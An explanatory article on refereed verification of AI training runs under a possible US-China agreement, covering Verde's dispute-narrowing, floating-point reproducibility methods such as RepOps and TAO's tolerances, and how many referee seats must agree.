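# Splitting the referee role in disputes over AI training among parties that distrust each other

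## What does a referee decide in a dispute over an AI training run, and why split the job?

Refereed verification of AI training is a family of methods for settling whether a developer trained a model the way it claims. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine how it behaves, in a long sequence of small steps. Each step runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. A large run occupies thousands of chips for months, so someone who doubts the claim can't simply repeat it. In a refereed dispute, two parties who disagree about a run compare their records to find the one small computation they disagree on, and a referee checks only that computation.

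The technique comes from cloud computing, where a customer wants to know whether a hired server did the work it was given. Interest in using it between states comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs, with verification as a key part because the members do not trust each other. Under such an agreement, a state or developer (the prover) would declare its training runs, and another party (the challenger) could dispute a declaration. A referee would then have to decide who is right, and it is hard to find one that both the United States and China would accept. Splitting the role gives the final decision to several seat holders, who rule by majority or some stricter threshold.

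### Commitments and hash trees

A dispute over records only works if neither party can rewrite its records halfway through. Each party therefore publishes commitments as it goes. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes. Changing a single digit of the file changes the string beyond recognition, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, a property that cryptographers call collision resistance. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights has fixed those weights without showing them. If it later hands over different ones, anybody can hash them and see the mismatch. (The secrecy holds only for data that nobody can guess. For short or predictable data, a party mixes in a random string before hashing.)

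A hash tree, or Merkle tree, does the same for a long list. The party hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For four items with hashes h1 to h4, the root is H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). To prove that the third item belongs to the list, the party reveals that item, h4 and H(h1, h2), and the checker recomputes the root from them. For a list of 1,000 items, this proof needs about ten hashes, or 320 bytes, and the checker doesn't see the other 999 items.

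### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, asked how a client with a weak computer can get a reliable answer from powerful servers it does not trust. The client gives the same job to two or more servers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If two servers disagree, the client looks for the step where they diverged. Both began in the same state and ended in different ones, so at some step they must have gone in with the same state and come out with different ones. To find it, the client asks both servers for a hash of their state at the midpoint of the computation. If the hashes match, the step is in the second half, and if they differ, there is one in the first. The client then repeats the question on that half, and so on until one step remains, which takes about twenty questions for a computation of a million steps. Finally, the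 client runs that step itself, which shows that at least one of the servers computed it incorrectly.

The protocol guarantees that the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, no matter how many others lie. By comparison, taking the majority answer from five servers would require three honest ones. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol requires only a collision-resistant hash function. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on live cloud servers.

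Cryptographers know how to construct a mathematical proof that a prover ran a program correctly, which would make a referee unnecessary, but the computation required is an obstacle. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. They cite about fifteen minutes of proving for one training step of a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation, since two parties run the program, but Arun and colleagues estimate that the total is less than ten times that of running it once.

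### How Verde narrows a dispute

Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed mostly at the company Gensyn AI, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. This is difficult because a model in training has a much larger state than an ordinary program, whose state fits in a computer's memory and hashes quickly. The model's state consists of all its weights plus the running statistics of the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments). For a model with eight billion parameters, hashing this state once took about fifteen seconds on the machine they used. Hashing it after every step of a long run would take too long, so Verde works in two phases.

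In phase one, the referee looks for the first training step on which the parties differ. Each party saves N checkpoints at regular intervals during the run and sends the referee their hashes. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which the two lists agree and the first on which they differ. Both parties then re-run only the stretch between those two, with finer checkpoints, and the process repeats until the stretch is a single step long. Each party redoes a share of the run equal to 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ..., or 1/(N − 1), which is just over 5% for 20 checkpoints and about 1% for 100. More checkpoints need more storage. For the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes.

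To repeat even one training step, the referee would have to receive a checkpoint of many gigabytes and own a machine able to process it. In phase two, the referee therefore looks within the step for the first operator on which the parties differ. An operator is an elementary operation, such as a matrix multiplication, that takes in arrays of numbers (tensors) and produces others. A training step is a graph of these operators, covering the forward pass (which computes the model's outputs), the backward pass (which computes how much each weight contributed to the error) and the update of the weights. For every operator in the graph, each party records which operators feed it, which ones it feeds, what operation it performs, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. Each party then hashes each record and sends the hashes in an agreed order. The referee finds the first place where the two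 lists differ, and both parties reveal their records for that place.

In phase two, a party might try to submit different records from the ones behind its earlier claims, to help its case. Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint commitment the root of a hash tree whose leaves are the operator records of the step that led to that checkpoint. The referee can then recompute the root from the records it receives and compare it with the commitment from phase one.

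The two opened records must differ in at least one field, and what the referee does next depends on which.

If the parties disagree about the graph structure, one of them has named the wrong operation or connected it to the wrong neighbours. The referee knows which model they were supposed to train, so it looks up the correct structure.

If they differ in the hash of an input tensor, the referee traces where that input came from. An input that comes straight from the starting checkpoint, such as a weight, has its hash in a tree whose root both parties have accepted. The referee asks each party for a membership proof, which only the honest one can supply. If the input comes from another operator, that operator is earlier in the list, where the parties still agreed. The referee opens that operator's record and checks which of the two hashes is among its outputs.

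The referee has to calculate something only when the records agree on structure and inputs but differ in an output. It then performs the one-step check in the strict sense: it obtains the input tensors, runs the operator and compares the result with the two claimed outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If that is still too much, the parties can split the operator into smaller pieces. The largest operation in most current language models can be split into matrix-vector products that each fit in tens of megabytes.

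### A dispute in numbers

Suppose that a prover declares a run of 100,000 steps and has saved 1,000 checkpoints, one every 100 steps. A challenger who has repeated the run says that the final model is wrong. Each sends the referee 1,000 hashes, 32 kilobytes in all. The lists agree up to checkpoint 612 and differ at checkpoint 613, so both parties re-run steps 61,201 to 61,300 and send a hash for each. These agree after step 61,236 and differ after step 61,237. The parties have now found the disputed training step at the price of redoing a thousandth of the run. (They have paid in storage, though. A thousand copies of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, at four bytes per weight, fill 32 terabytes.)

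Suppose the graph for one step has 5,000 operators. Each party sends 5,000 record hashes (160 kilobytes), and the first mismatch is at operator 2,118, a matrix multiplication in the forward pass. The opened records list the same operation, neighbours and input hashes, but different output hashes. The referee asks for the two input matrices, hashes them to check that both parties committed to them, and multiplies them. In a small example, one matrix might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the other rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The challenger's product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), while the prover's has 44 instead of 43. The correct entry is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43, so the prover loses. Its claim about the whole run fails because every later checkpoint was built on that number.

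### One honest party and an honest referee

The guarantee of refereed delegation depends on two separate assumptions, that at least one of the computing parties is honest and that the referee is honest.

The honest-party assumption can fail without outright collusion. Suppose that, in the example above, the challenger made the error at step 61,237 and the prover cheated at step 80,000. The first difference is still at step 61,237, where the prover is right. The challenger therefore loses, and the referee accepts the prover's false final model without anyone checking step 80,000. Arun and colleagues make the general point that if every party is dishonest, the protocol convicts all but one of them and accepts a wrong result. A careless challenge can thus help a cheating prover. Having no challenge helps the prover even more, because the referee acts only when parties disagree.

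Rivalry between states gives some comfort on this point. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a weak judge who must pick the better of two models with the help of two competing provers. It observes that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both sides are merely self-interested, provided that their goals conflict. The paper supports this observation with evidence from systems already in use, but does not prove it. States also have many goals, and a government might drop a well-founded challenge in return for something it wants more, such as a tariff cut. Letting many parties challenge is better protection, but a challenger has to be able to repeat the prover's work, and the prover regards its data and code as secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests partial re-running in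 a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and calls such trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

Replacing one referee with five affects only the assumption that the referee is honest. If both parties' claims are false, five honest referees will rule correctly between them, and the winning claim will still be false.

That assumption is safe in the setting for which computer scientists devised these protocols. Verde calls for a "neutral referee" and adds that this may be the client. The client ordered the computation, so it has good reason to want the right answer, and it harms only itself if it misjudges the last step. A treaty has no such client. Its referee will be deciding whether a great power violated the treaty, and will have allies, suppliers and a budget that could sway the decision.

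Blockchain engineers faced a version of this problem before diplomats did. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses a smart contract as the referee. This is a program that the many computers of a blockchain run in parallel, so no single owner controls the ruling. Arun and colleagues consider doing the same for Verde but note that Ethereum's virtual machine has no native support for the fractional arithmetic that neural networks use. States would also object because a public ledger shows its inputs to everyone.

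### What a captured referee could do

The crudest way for a referee to cheat is to misjudge the last step, by reporting 44 when the product is 43, accepting a bad membership proof, or misreading the model's specification. It is also the riskiest, because the loser can point to the commitments and publish the inputs so that anyone can redo the calculation. The more sensitive the inputs are, the weaker this remedy is. If the disputed matrix is a slice of a frontier model's weights, the injured party may prefer losing the case to publishing them, and a captured referee can count on that.

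A referee can also cheat less visibly, through procedure. In phase one, it can point the parties to an interval that is too late, where they already start from different states, and so produce a "dispute" in which both computed correctly from their own starting states. It can also ignore a filing and claim that it never arrived, or misapply a deadline. Every workable protocol needs deadlines, since a party about to lose would otherwise stop answering, and the natural penalty for silence is to lose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide. Under a rule like that, a referee can turn an honest prover into a violator by marking a prompt answer as late. Outsiders can't detect this by redoing the computation, because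 the computation doesn't show when a message arrived.

When several referees share the job, each party can send every filing to all of them, so no single referee can quietly lose one. A single captured referee also can't decide the last step, as long as the threshold requires more than one vote.

### Three ways to split the job

The referee can be a panel of states. Each state's laboratory receives the disputed tensors, performs the one-step check and casts a vote. No single state then controls the outcome, but each has foreign policy interests and may vote with its allies regardless of the evidence.

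Universities, national AI institutes, standards bodies and perhaps an international agency can vote. Their staff would risk their professional reputations by getting a multiplication wrong, which gives some assurance. But their funding often comes indirectly from the same governments that are in the dispute.

In device attestation, chips from several makers each run the disputed operator and sign a statement of what they ran and what came out. A ruling stands if enough of the signed statements match. The worry is then about planted or accidental flaws in hardware that few people can inspect, rather than about the referee's interests. Devices also cover less of the referee's job. A chip can multiply matrices and timestamp a message, but somebody still has to decide whether a power cut excuses a late filing. The forms of referee can also be combined, for instance by having five states each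 vote through a device it chose.

Any of these is practical because the dispute has already been narrowed to a few matrix multiplications. Five referees can each repeat those with very little computation, while retraining a frontier model five times would be impractical. Refereed delegation removed the need for an honest majority among the parties that compute, but a majority-rule referee needs one among the parties that judge. How demanding this requirement is depends on how many seats must agree and on whether honest seats get the same answer. Different chips don't give the same answer by default, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently.

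Adding referees harms secrecy more than it strains the budget. Verde's referee holds the model's structure, initial weights and training data. This is harmless when the referee is the customer who supplied them, but between rival states, each additional referee is another place they can leak from.

### What a dispute cannot settle

A dispute starts from a declaration, so if a state trains a model on chips it never declared, there is no commitment to challenge and no step to re-run. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts, checking that declared uses of computing power were what the declaration claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Refereed disputes contribute directly only to the first part. They help with the second indirectly, through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. If inspectors know how many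 chips a data centre has, and re-running confirms what most of the chip-hours were used for, they can argue that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. This requires counting the chips first, so Scher and Thiergart put locating them ahead of everything else. They expect tracking the chip supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

Even for a declared run, the referee decides only whether the training matched the declaration. A prover that declares a poisoned data set and trains on it faithfully will win every dispute. A true account of a run also doesn't establish that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues note that a party can verify that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train and still need a separate analysis of whether that number is relevant to the danger.

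### Where things stand at the end of 2026

As far as is publicly known, no state has yet submitted a training run to any referee. Verde is a working implementation, but Arun and colleagues tested its reproducible arithmetic on single graphics cards and on models of up to eight billion parameters. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, a case they left to future work. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the wider set of verification mechanisms needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many had "yet to be built or stress-tested".

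Developers have since started building prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which taps the network links of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in order to recompute what they did. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Because these are developers' accounts of work in progress, they are evidence that prototypes exist but little evidence of how well they work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), the most recent survey of the options, still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

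Diplomacy on AI is less advanced than the engineering. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that at a summit in Washington later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By mid-November the channel was not yet operating. The next talks are to cover warnings about safety problems and ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. Shared test methods are the closest of these topics to verification, but they are still some way from letting a rival dispute a training run.

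Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. Most split referees would depend on a multilateral arrangement, which looks even further off. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump said during the Shenzhen trip that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

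## Will honest referees get the same answer?

In the worked example, the disputed matrices held whole numbers, so every referee who multiplies correctly gets 43. The numbers inside a neural network are mostly fractions, which chips store in rounded form. Two chips can correctly multiply the same pair of matrices and still return slightly different results, so honest seats on a split referee could disagree about a multiplication. Two tensors that differ in one digit also have completely different hashes, so even before the referee gets involved, a prover and a challenger who both followed the declared recipe would appear to diverge in the first training step.

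### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store fractions in floating-point formats, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. When the result of an operation has more digits than the format holds, the chip rounds it.

Because of this rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the FP16 numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding the third gives 1. Starting with the last two gives −65,503, which FP16 can't hold because its numbers at that size are 32 apart. The chip rounds this to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0. Both answers comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which fixes how a chip rounds each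 operation but leaves the order of a long sum to the programmer.

One entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) spreads that sum over many small cores and combines the partial results in a pattern that suits its core count and memory, so the pattern differs between GPU models. A driver update can also change the last bits of a result even if the program stays the same, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Matrix units also differ in where they round partial sums, even between GPUs from the same maker. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two vectors of four numbers on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 returned 0.0020, which is correct, and the L40S returned 0.

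Each step of a training run builds on the last, so small differences grow. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and on an Nvidia GPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With the makers' standard matrix software, the two runs' losses (the measure of error) differed from the first step. The median difference was about 1%, and the largest was 13% on web text and 20% on program code. These runs used a 4-bit format, which is more sensitive than the usual 16-bit ones. Still, a referee who compared only the final models could not tell an honest run from a slightly dishonest one.

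### Forcing identical results

Arun and colleagues built a library called RepOps (reproducible operators) so that Verde could compare hashes. It fixes the order of additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can work on many entries at once without affecting the result. Within an entry, RepOps adds the products one after another, from first to last, on every GPU. This leaves some cores idle, and the extra time compared with Nvidia's own optimised operators varies a lot:

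| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Fixing the order of operations slows large matrix multiplications less than small ones, because the large ones still keep the cores busy. On a T4, the overhead for a large matrix multiplication levels off at about 35%, compared with roughly 200% for matrices of size 256.

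None of this matters to a referee who runs a single operator, but it does matter to the prover. The prover's commitments contain hashes of every operator's output, so it has to use the reproducible operators for the entire run, before any dispute arises. The first version of RepOps also worked only on one GPU at a time and only in FP32, the format in which chips most widely follow IEEE 754, whereas modern training commonly uses shorter formats.

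*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets each GPU add in its usual order and removes the differences afterwards. The trainer and the auditor both compute in FP64, which keeps about 16 digits, and round each layer's output to FP32. Their results normally differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while another computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

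Copying the trainer's rounding direction is only safe near a halfway point. If the trainer got 2.9999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor who got 3.0001 and also rounded up would get 4. So the trainer logs a direction only for values that are far enough from the nearest FP32 number, and marks the rest "ignore".

With these logs, the trainer and auditor got exactly the same model for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The tests covered a full training run of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Even after compression, the log for GPT-2 took up 18 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions. At that rate, 100,000 steps of training even this small model would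 produce almost two terabytes of logs.

The log also gives the trainer some influence over the outcome. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the n values where rounding could go either way and choose among up to 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues expect little harm from this, since n is small and all of those models come from the declared data and recipe, but they want further study. Arun and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nothing guarantees the discrepancies stay within the extra digits. The method also requires computing in a higher precision than the model needs, whereas modern training uses low precision to save time and memory.

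### Many GPUs, short formats and rival makers

Several groups have since worked on these limits. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended RepOps to a run of about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs in six servers. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using 8-bit integers for most of the arithmetic. They fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their results, and made the order of the training data independent of the number of GPUs. An auditor with a single machine can now replay any of the roughly 81,000 steps by computing each GPU's share in turn and adding the results in the same order as the cluster did. Donaghy and colleagues support replay on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips, so seats with quite different machines could check the same step.

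Training with RepOps was 5.2 times slower than with standard 16-bit software when run on six servers, and 6.8 times slower on one. Hashing the state after every step cut the speed by about another fifth. Supporting more kinds of hardware also restricts how all the other chips compute. For example, Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all other chips do the same. The library is also proprietary, and a state would want to inspect it before relying on it for a ruling.

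Fixing the order of additions isn't enough for the shortest formats, because chip makers round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding wherever they can, since a sum without rounding comes out the same in any order. They can do this because of their format, MXFP4, in which each 4-bit value is a small multiple of one half and each block of 32 values shares a scale that is a power of two. Every product in a sum is therefore a whole-number multiple of some common unit, and FP32 can hold whole numbers up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) exactly. If the absolute values of the products, measured in that unit, add up to less than 2^24, no partial sum needs rounding. This condition held for 99.2% of the matrix outputs in one of their training runs. The software tests for it with quick upper estimates and uses a wider format to recompute the sums that don't pass.

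With this method, 200 training steps gave identical weights on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Training took 12% to 60% longer than ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77% longer for smaller ones. At the larger sizes it was still at least as fast as 16-bit training, so a developer that is moving to 4 bits anyway would get a smaller speed-up rather than a slowdown. The evidence is limited, though, because no run used more than four GPUs, and in the comparison between AMD and Nvidia the GPUs never had to combine parts of the same sum.

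Most other work covers chips from a single maker. Nvidia's own deterministic training mode adds only about 2% overhead, according to Rhyner and colleagues, but it repeats a result only if the number and arrangement of GPUs stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results for part of a model's computation on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and calls agreement between different makers' GPUs an open problem. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes requiring everyone to use the same GPU architecture. A panel of referees could adopt that rule now, but a flaw in the chosen architecture would then mislead every referee.

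The prover may be able to train at full speed on its usual software and only have to declare which GPU it used. Badash and colleagues used test inputs to work out the order in which Nvidia's matrix units add and where they round. They then wrote a simulator that reproduces the results bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Its results matched for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and it covers three GPU generations. The referee also has to know how the software divides up a large multiplication, which Nvidia doesn't fully disclose for its cuBLAS library. Yang and colleagues have reconstructed that too, with a perfect match on three recent GPU models except for a bug they found in cuBLAS. In principle, each seat could therefore recompute a disputed matrix multiplication exactly as the prover's GPU performed it, but a training step involves much more than matrix multiplication.

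Some developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as easier debugging. Yang and colleagues describe the software behind DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as deterministic from end to end, with matrix multiplication that is mostly as fast as the standard kind. This suggests that a frontier developer can make training repeatable without slowing it down much, but a referee with different chips might still get different bits.

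### Accepting a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), presented at the EuroSys conference, instead allows for honest GPUs producing different results and checks only whether the prover's result is close enough.

The model's owner first measures how far apart honest results are. In the experiments, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four Nvidia GPUs (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs entry by entry and recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median. They took the largest value of each percentile over all pairs and inputs and tripled it for safety. For example, if the largest median difference was 2 millionths, the threshold for the median is 6 millionths. The owner publishes these thresholds along with commitments to the weights and the model's graph, so that nobody can change them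 during a dispute.

The parties then narrow a dispute much as in Verde, except that they check whether outputs are close enough rather than equal. The prover cuts the graph into consecutive slices. The challenger re-runs them and picks the first slice whose output differs from the prover's by more than the thresholds allow. The two repeat this within that slice until one operator is left. With two slices per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation of running the model once. With twelve or more slices per round, three rounds were enough for one of the models.

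There are two ways to judge the last operator. The cheaper one uses a mathematical limit on how much rounding can distort a result. For a sum of n numbers x1, ..., xn, the computed result can differ from the exact one by at most

γ × (|x1| + ... + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−24 or about 0.00000006 in FP32. This worst case requires all the rounding errors to push in the same direction. If they are independent and average out to zero, γ shrinks to roughly 4u√n, with a confidence of at least 99.93%. Take a sum of 4,096 terms whose absolute values add up to 1,000. The strict bound allows an error of 0.24, and the probabilistic one 0.015. A prover whose result lies outside the bound loses without any vote.

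If the result lies inside the bound, it could still be wrong, because real errors are much smaller than even the probabilistic bound. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The case then goes to a committee, which decides by majority vote. Each member re-runs the operator and uses the calibrated thresholds to compare the outcome with the prover's claim before voting.

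### How well TAO's checks held up

Yao and colleagues tested how much a prover could cheat without being caught on three models: the image classifier ResNet-152 and the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. (They also measured the resources used by disputes for a fourth, the image generator Stable Diffusion.) The simulated cheat knew all the limits and searched for small changes to intermediate results that would stay within them but change the model's answer.

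Attacks succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large and 12.6% on Qwen3-8B under the strict worst-case bound. Yao and colleagues therefore chose the probabilistic bound, under which the highest rate was 2.4%, on Qwen3-8B, and no attack on the other two models succeeded. No attack succeeded on any model under the calibrated thresholds, even after Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs never triggered a dispute.

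This is good evidence that the tighter check is worth having, but I have some reservations. Zero successes in 1,250 attempts per model is still compatible with a true success rate of around 0.2%, and somebody may devise a better attack. All four GPUs came from Nvidia, and all the arithmetic was FP32. Most importantly for treaty disputes, the tests covered running finished models, not training them. Yao and colleagues say that the protocol extends to training if the parties first search for the earliest bad step. But a prover that trains for 100,000 steps has 100,000 chances to push the result in a direction that suits it while staying within the allowed error. Badash and colleagues warn in general that a malicious provider could exploit tolerances in this way. The experiments found no sign that small deviations add up across the operators in one run of a model, but they did not test whether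 deviations add up across training steps.

TAO also assumes that most committee members are honest. The attack experiments don't test this assumption, because only the prover cheats in them. We therefore don't know how the vote would turn out if, for example, one committee member in five worked for the prover.

Yao and colleagues describe the committee's pay as a fixed amount, whatever the outcome. In their formulas for random audits, however, members receive a fee if they clear the prover and a share of the prover's forfeited deposit if they convict. Both amounts must exceed the cost of the check, but the formulas don't require them to be equal. If the deposit is large, members earn more by convicting, which could decide votes in a borderline case. A treaty could easily avoid this by paying each member the same for either ruling.

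Allowing a tolerance also weakens secrecy. With exact arithmetic, the parties can find the disputed operator by comparing hashes and reveal data only at the end. A hash can't show that two tensors are nearly equal, so under a tolerance the challenger needs the prover's intermediate results in every round. For training, the challenger would also have to start each stretch from the prover's checkpoint, because its own weights would have drifted from the prover's by then. This doesn't matter for openly published models, which are TAO's main use, but a state training a secret model would have to give its rival large parts of it.

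### A borderline result

With a tolerance, honest referees can cast different votes. Suppose the tolerance for one disputed number is 10 (in some tiny unit) and the prover claims 500. Five honest referees recompute it on different GPUs and get 489, 491, 491, 492 and 493. The first finds a difference of 11 and votes to convict. The other four find differences between 7 and 9 and vote to accept. Under majority rule, the claim is accepted. If the rules require unanimity, there is no ruling, even though nobody has cheated or made an error.

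The outcome depends on where exactly the claim falls:

| Prover's claim | Votes to accept | Votes to convict |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | 5 | 0 |
| 500 or 501 | 4 | 1 |
| 502 | 2 | 3 |
| 503 | 1 | 4 |
| 504 | 0 | 5 |

The zone in which honest referees split is as wide as the spread of their own answers, which here range from 489 to 493. (TAO compares percentiles of many differences, not a single number, but honest referees can still disagree about results near any cut-off.) A dishonest prover that knows the panel's hardware can aim for this zone if it expects to benefit from a deadlock. A captured referee can also vote wrongly there without being detected, because its vote looks like honest dissent.

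The panel can eliminate the zone without requiring anything of the prover if all five seats use the same reproducible arithmetic for their own calculation. They would then all get, say, 491 and find the same difference of 9. The prover can still train at full speed on ordinary software. Only the referees need the slow arithmetic, and they run just one operator. TAO's worst-case check already uses one standard calculation as its reference. The committee's check would need its thresholds recalibrated against such a reference, because they currently describe differences between pairs of ordinary GPUs.

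### Who sets the tolerance?

Once the referees agree on the number, the remaining dispute is over how large a difference to allow. In TAO, the model's owner calibrates the thresholds. In a treaty dispute the owner is the prover, so the accused party would decide how much error counts as innocent. Yao and colleagues note that others can easily verify the calibration afterwards, which is true if they are allowed to run the model.

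Even with verification, the parties still have to agree on which GPUs and inputs belong in the calibration. Each threshold depends on the largest difference between any two GPUs on the list, so adding one chip whose results are unusually different loosens the test for everybody. A state that makes its own chips has a legitimate reason to insist on including them, because its honest runs might otherwise fail, but a state that plans to cheat would make the same request. Letting the challenger set the tolerance is no better, since it could choose one so tight that honest provers fail.

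Yao and colleagues concede that new devices or software can push honest results outside the thresholds. They suggest maintaining a list of approved configurations and setting new thresholds after each such case. Whoever updates the list and thresholds can influence cases without voting on them. It would be safer to write the approved hardware, the calibration inputs and the safety margin into the agreement, and to freeze the thresholds for each run when the prover declares that run.

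Accepting results that are close enough doesn't work when a model has to choose one option from several. A tiny difference can change which next word a language model ranks as most likely, and everything after that word changes too. It can also change the choice in models that send each piece of text to one of several specialised parts of the network. For these cases Yao and colleagues propose a tie-break rule that the parties fix in advance, such as taking the first option in alphabetical order.

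### When a vote adds little

If the arithmetic is exact and the prover discloses the disputed inputs, anyone can redo the calculation and expose a false ruling, so using five referees instead of one adds almost nothing to the evidence. Somebody still has to issue an official ruling, and governments may prefer a panel on which they have a seat.

Exact arithmetic also means that honest panel members with working machines always agree, so a member who dissents has a faulty machine or is lying. Repeating the calculation shows which member is wrong. The panel could therefore require unanimity, since rounding differences would not divide honest members.

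These conditions are demanding, though. The prover must have trained with reproducible arithmetic, or on chips that the referees can simulate exactly, and the inputs must not be too sensitive to publish. If the inputs can't be published, only the seats can do the calculation, and everyone else has to rely on their reports. Several independent reports are then worth more than one, whether or not cryptography can keep the inputs hidden from the seats.

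A vote also matters for questions outside the computation, which re-running an operator can't answer. The panel may have to decide whether a driver update counts as a change to the declared configuration, or whether an ambiguous line in the declaration permits the optimizer setting that the prover used. It may also have to decide whether a filing was late, and the other seats' logs can show that a referee misreported the time.

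## How many referees must agree?

Suppose a panel has n referees and a ruling needs q votes. If every honest referee votes with the evidence, forcing a false ruling takes q captured referees. Blocking a correct ruling takes n − q + 1, which leaves the others one vote short. These two numbers add up to n + 1 for any q, so raising q by one means that forcing a false ruling takes one more captured referee and blocking a correct ruling takes one fewer.

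| Seats | Rule | Votes needed | Captured seats that can force a false ruling | Captured or absent seats that can block a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any of the three | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Majority or two-thirds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Unanimity | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Majority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Two-thirds | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Unanimity | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | Majority | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Two-thirds | 5 | 5 | 3 |
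| 7 | Unanimity | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Suppose a panel has n seats, a ruling takes q votes, and f captured seats must be unable to force a ruling or block one. They can't force one if q is at least f + 1, and they can't block one if the n − f honest seats can supply q votes themselves, so n − f must be at least q. Together, these conditions require n ≥ 2f + 1. At exactly that size, the only threshold that works is a simple majority, so a panel of five can withstand two captured seats if a ruling takes three votes. Adding a sixth seat doesn't protect against a third captured one, because a majority is then four votes and only three seats are honest.

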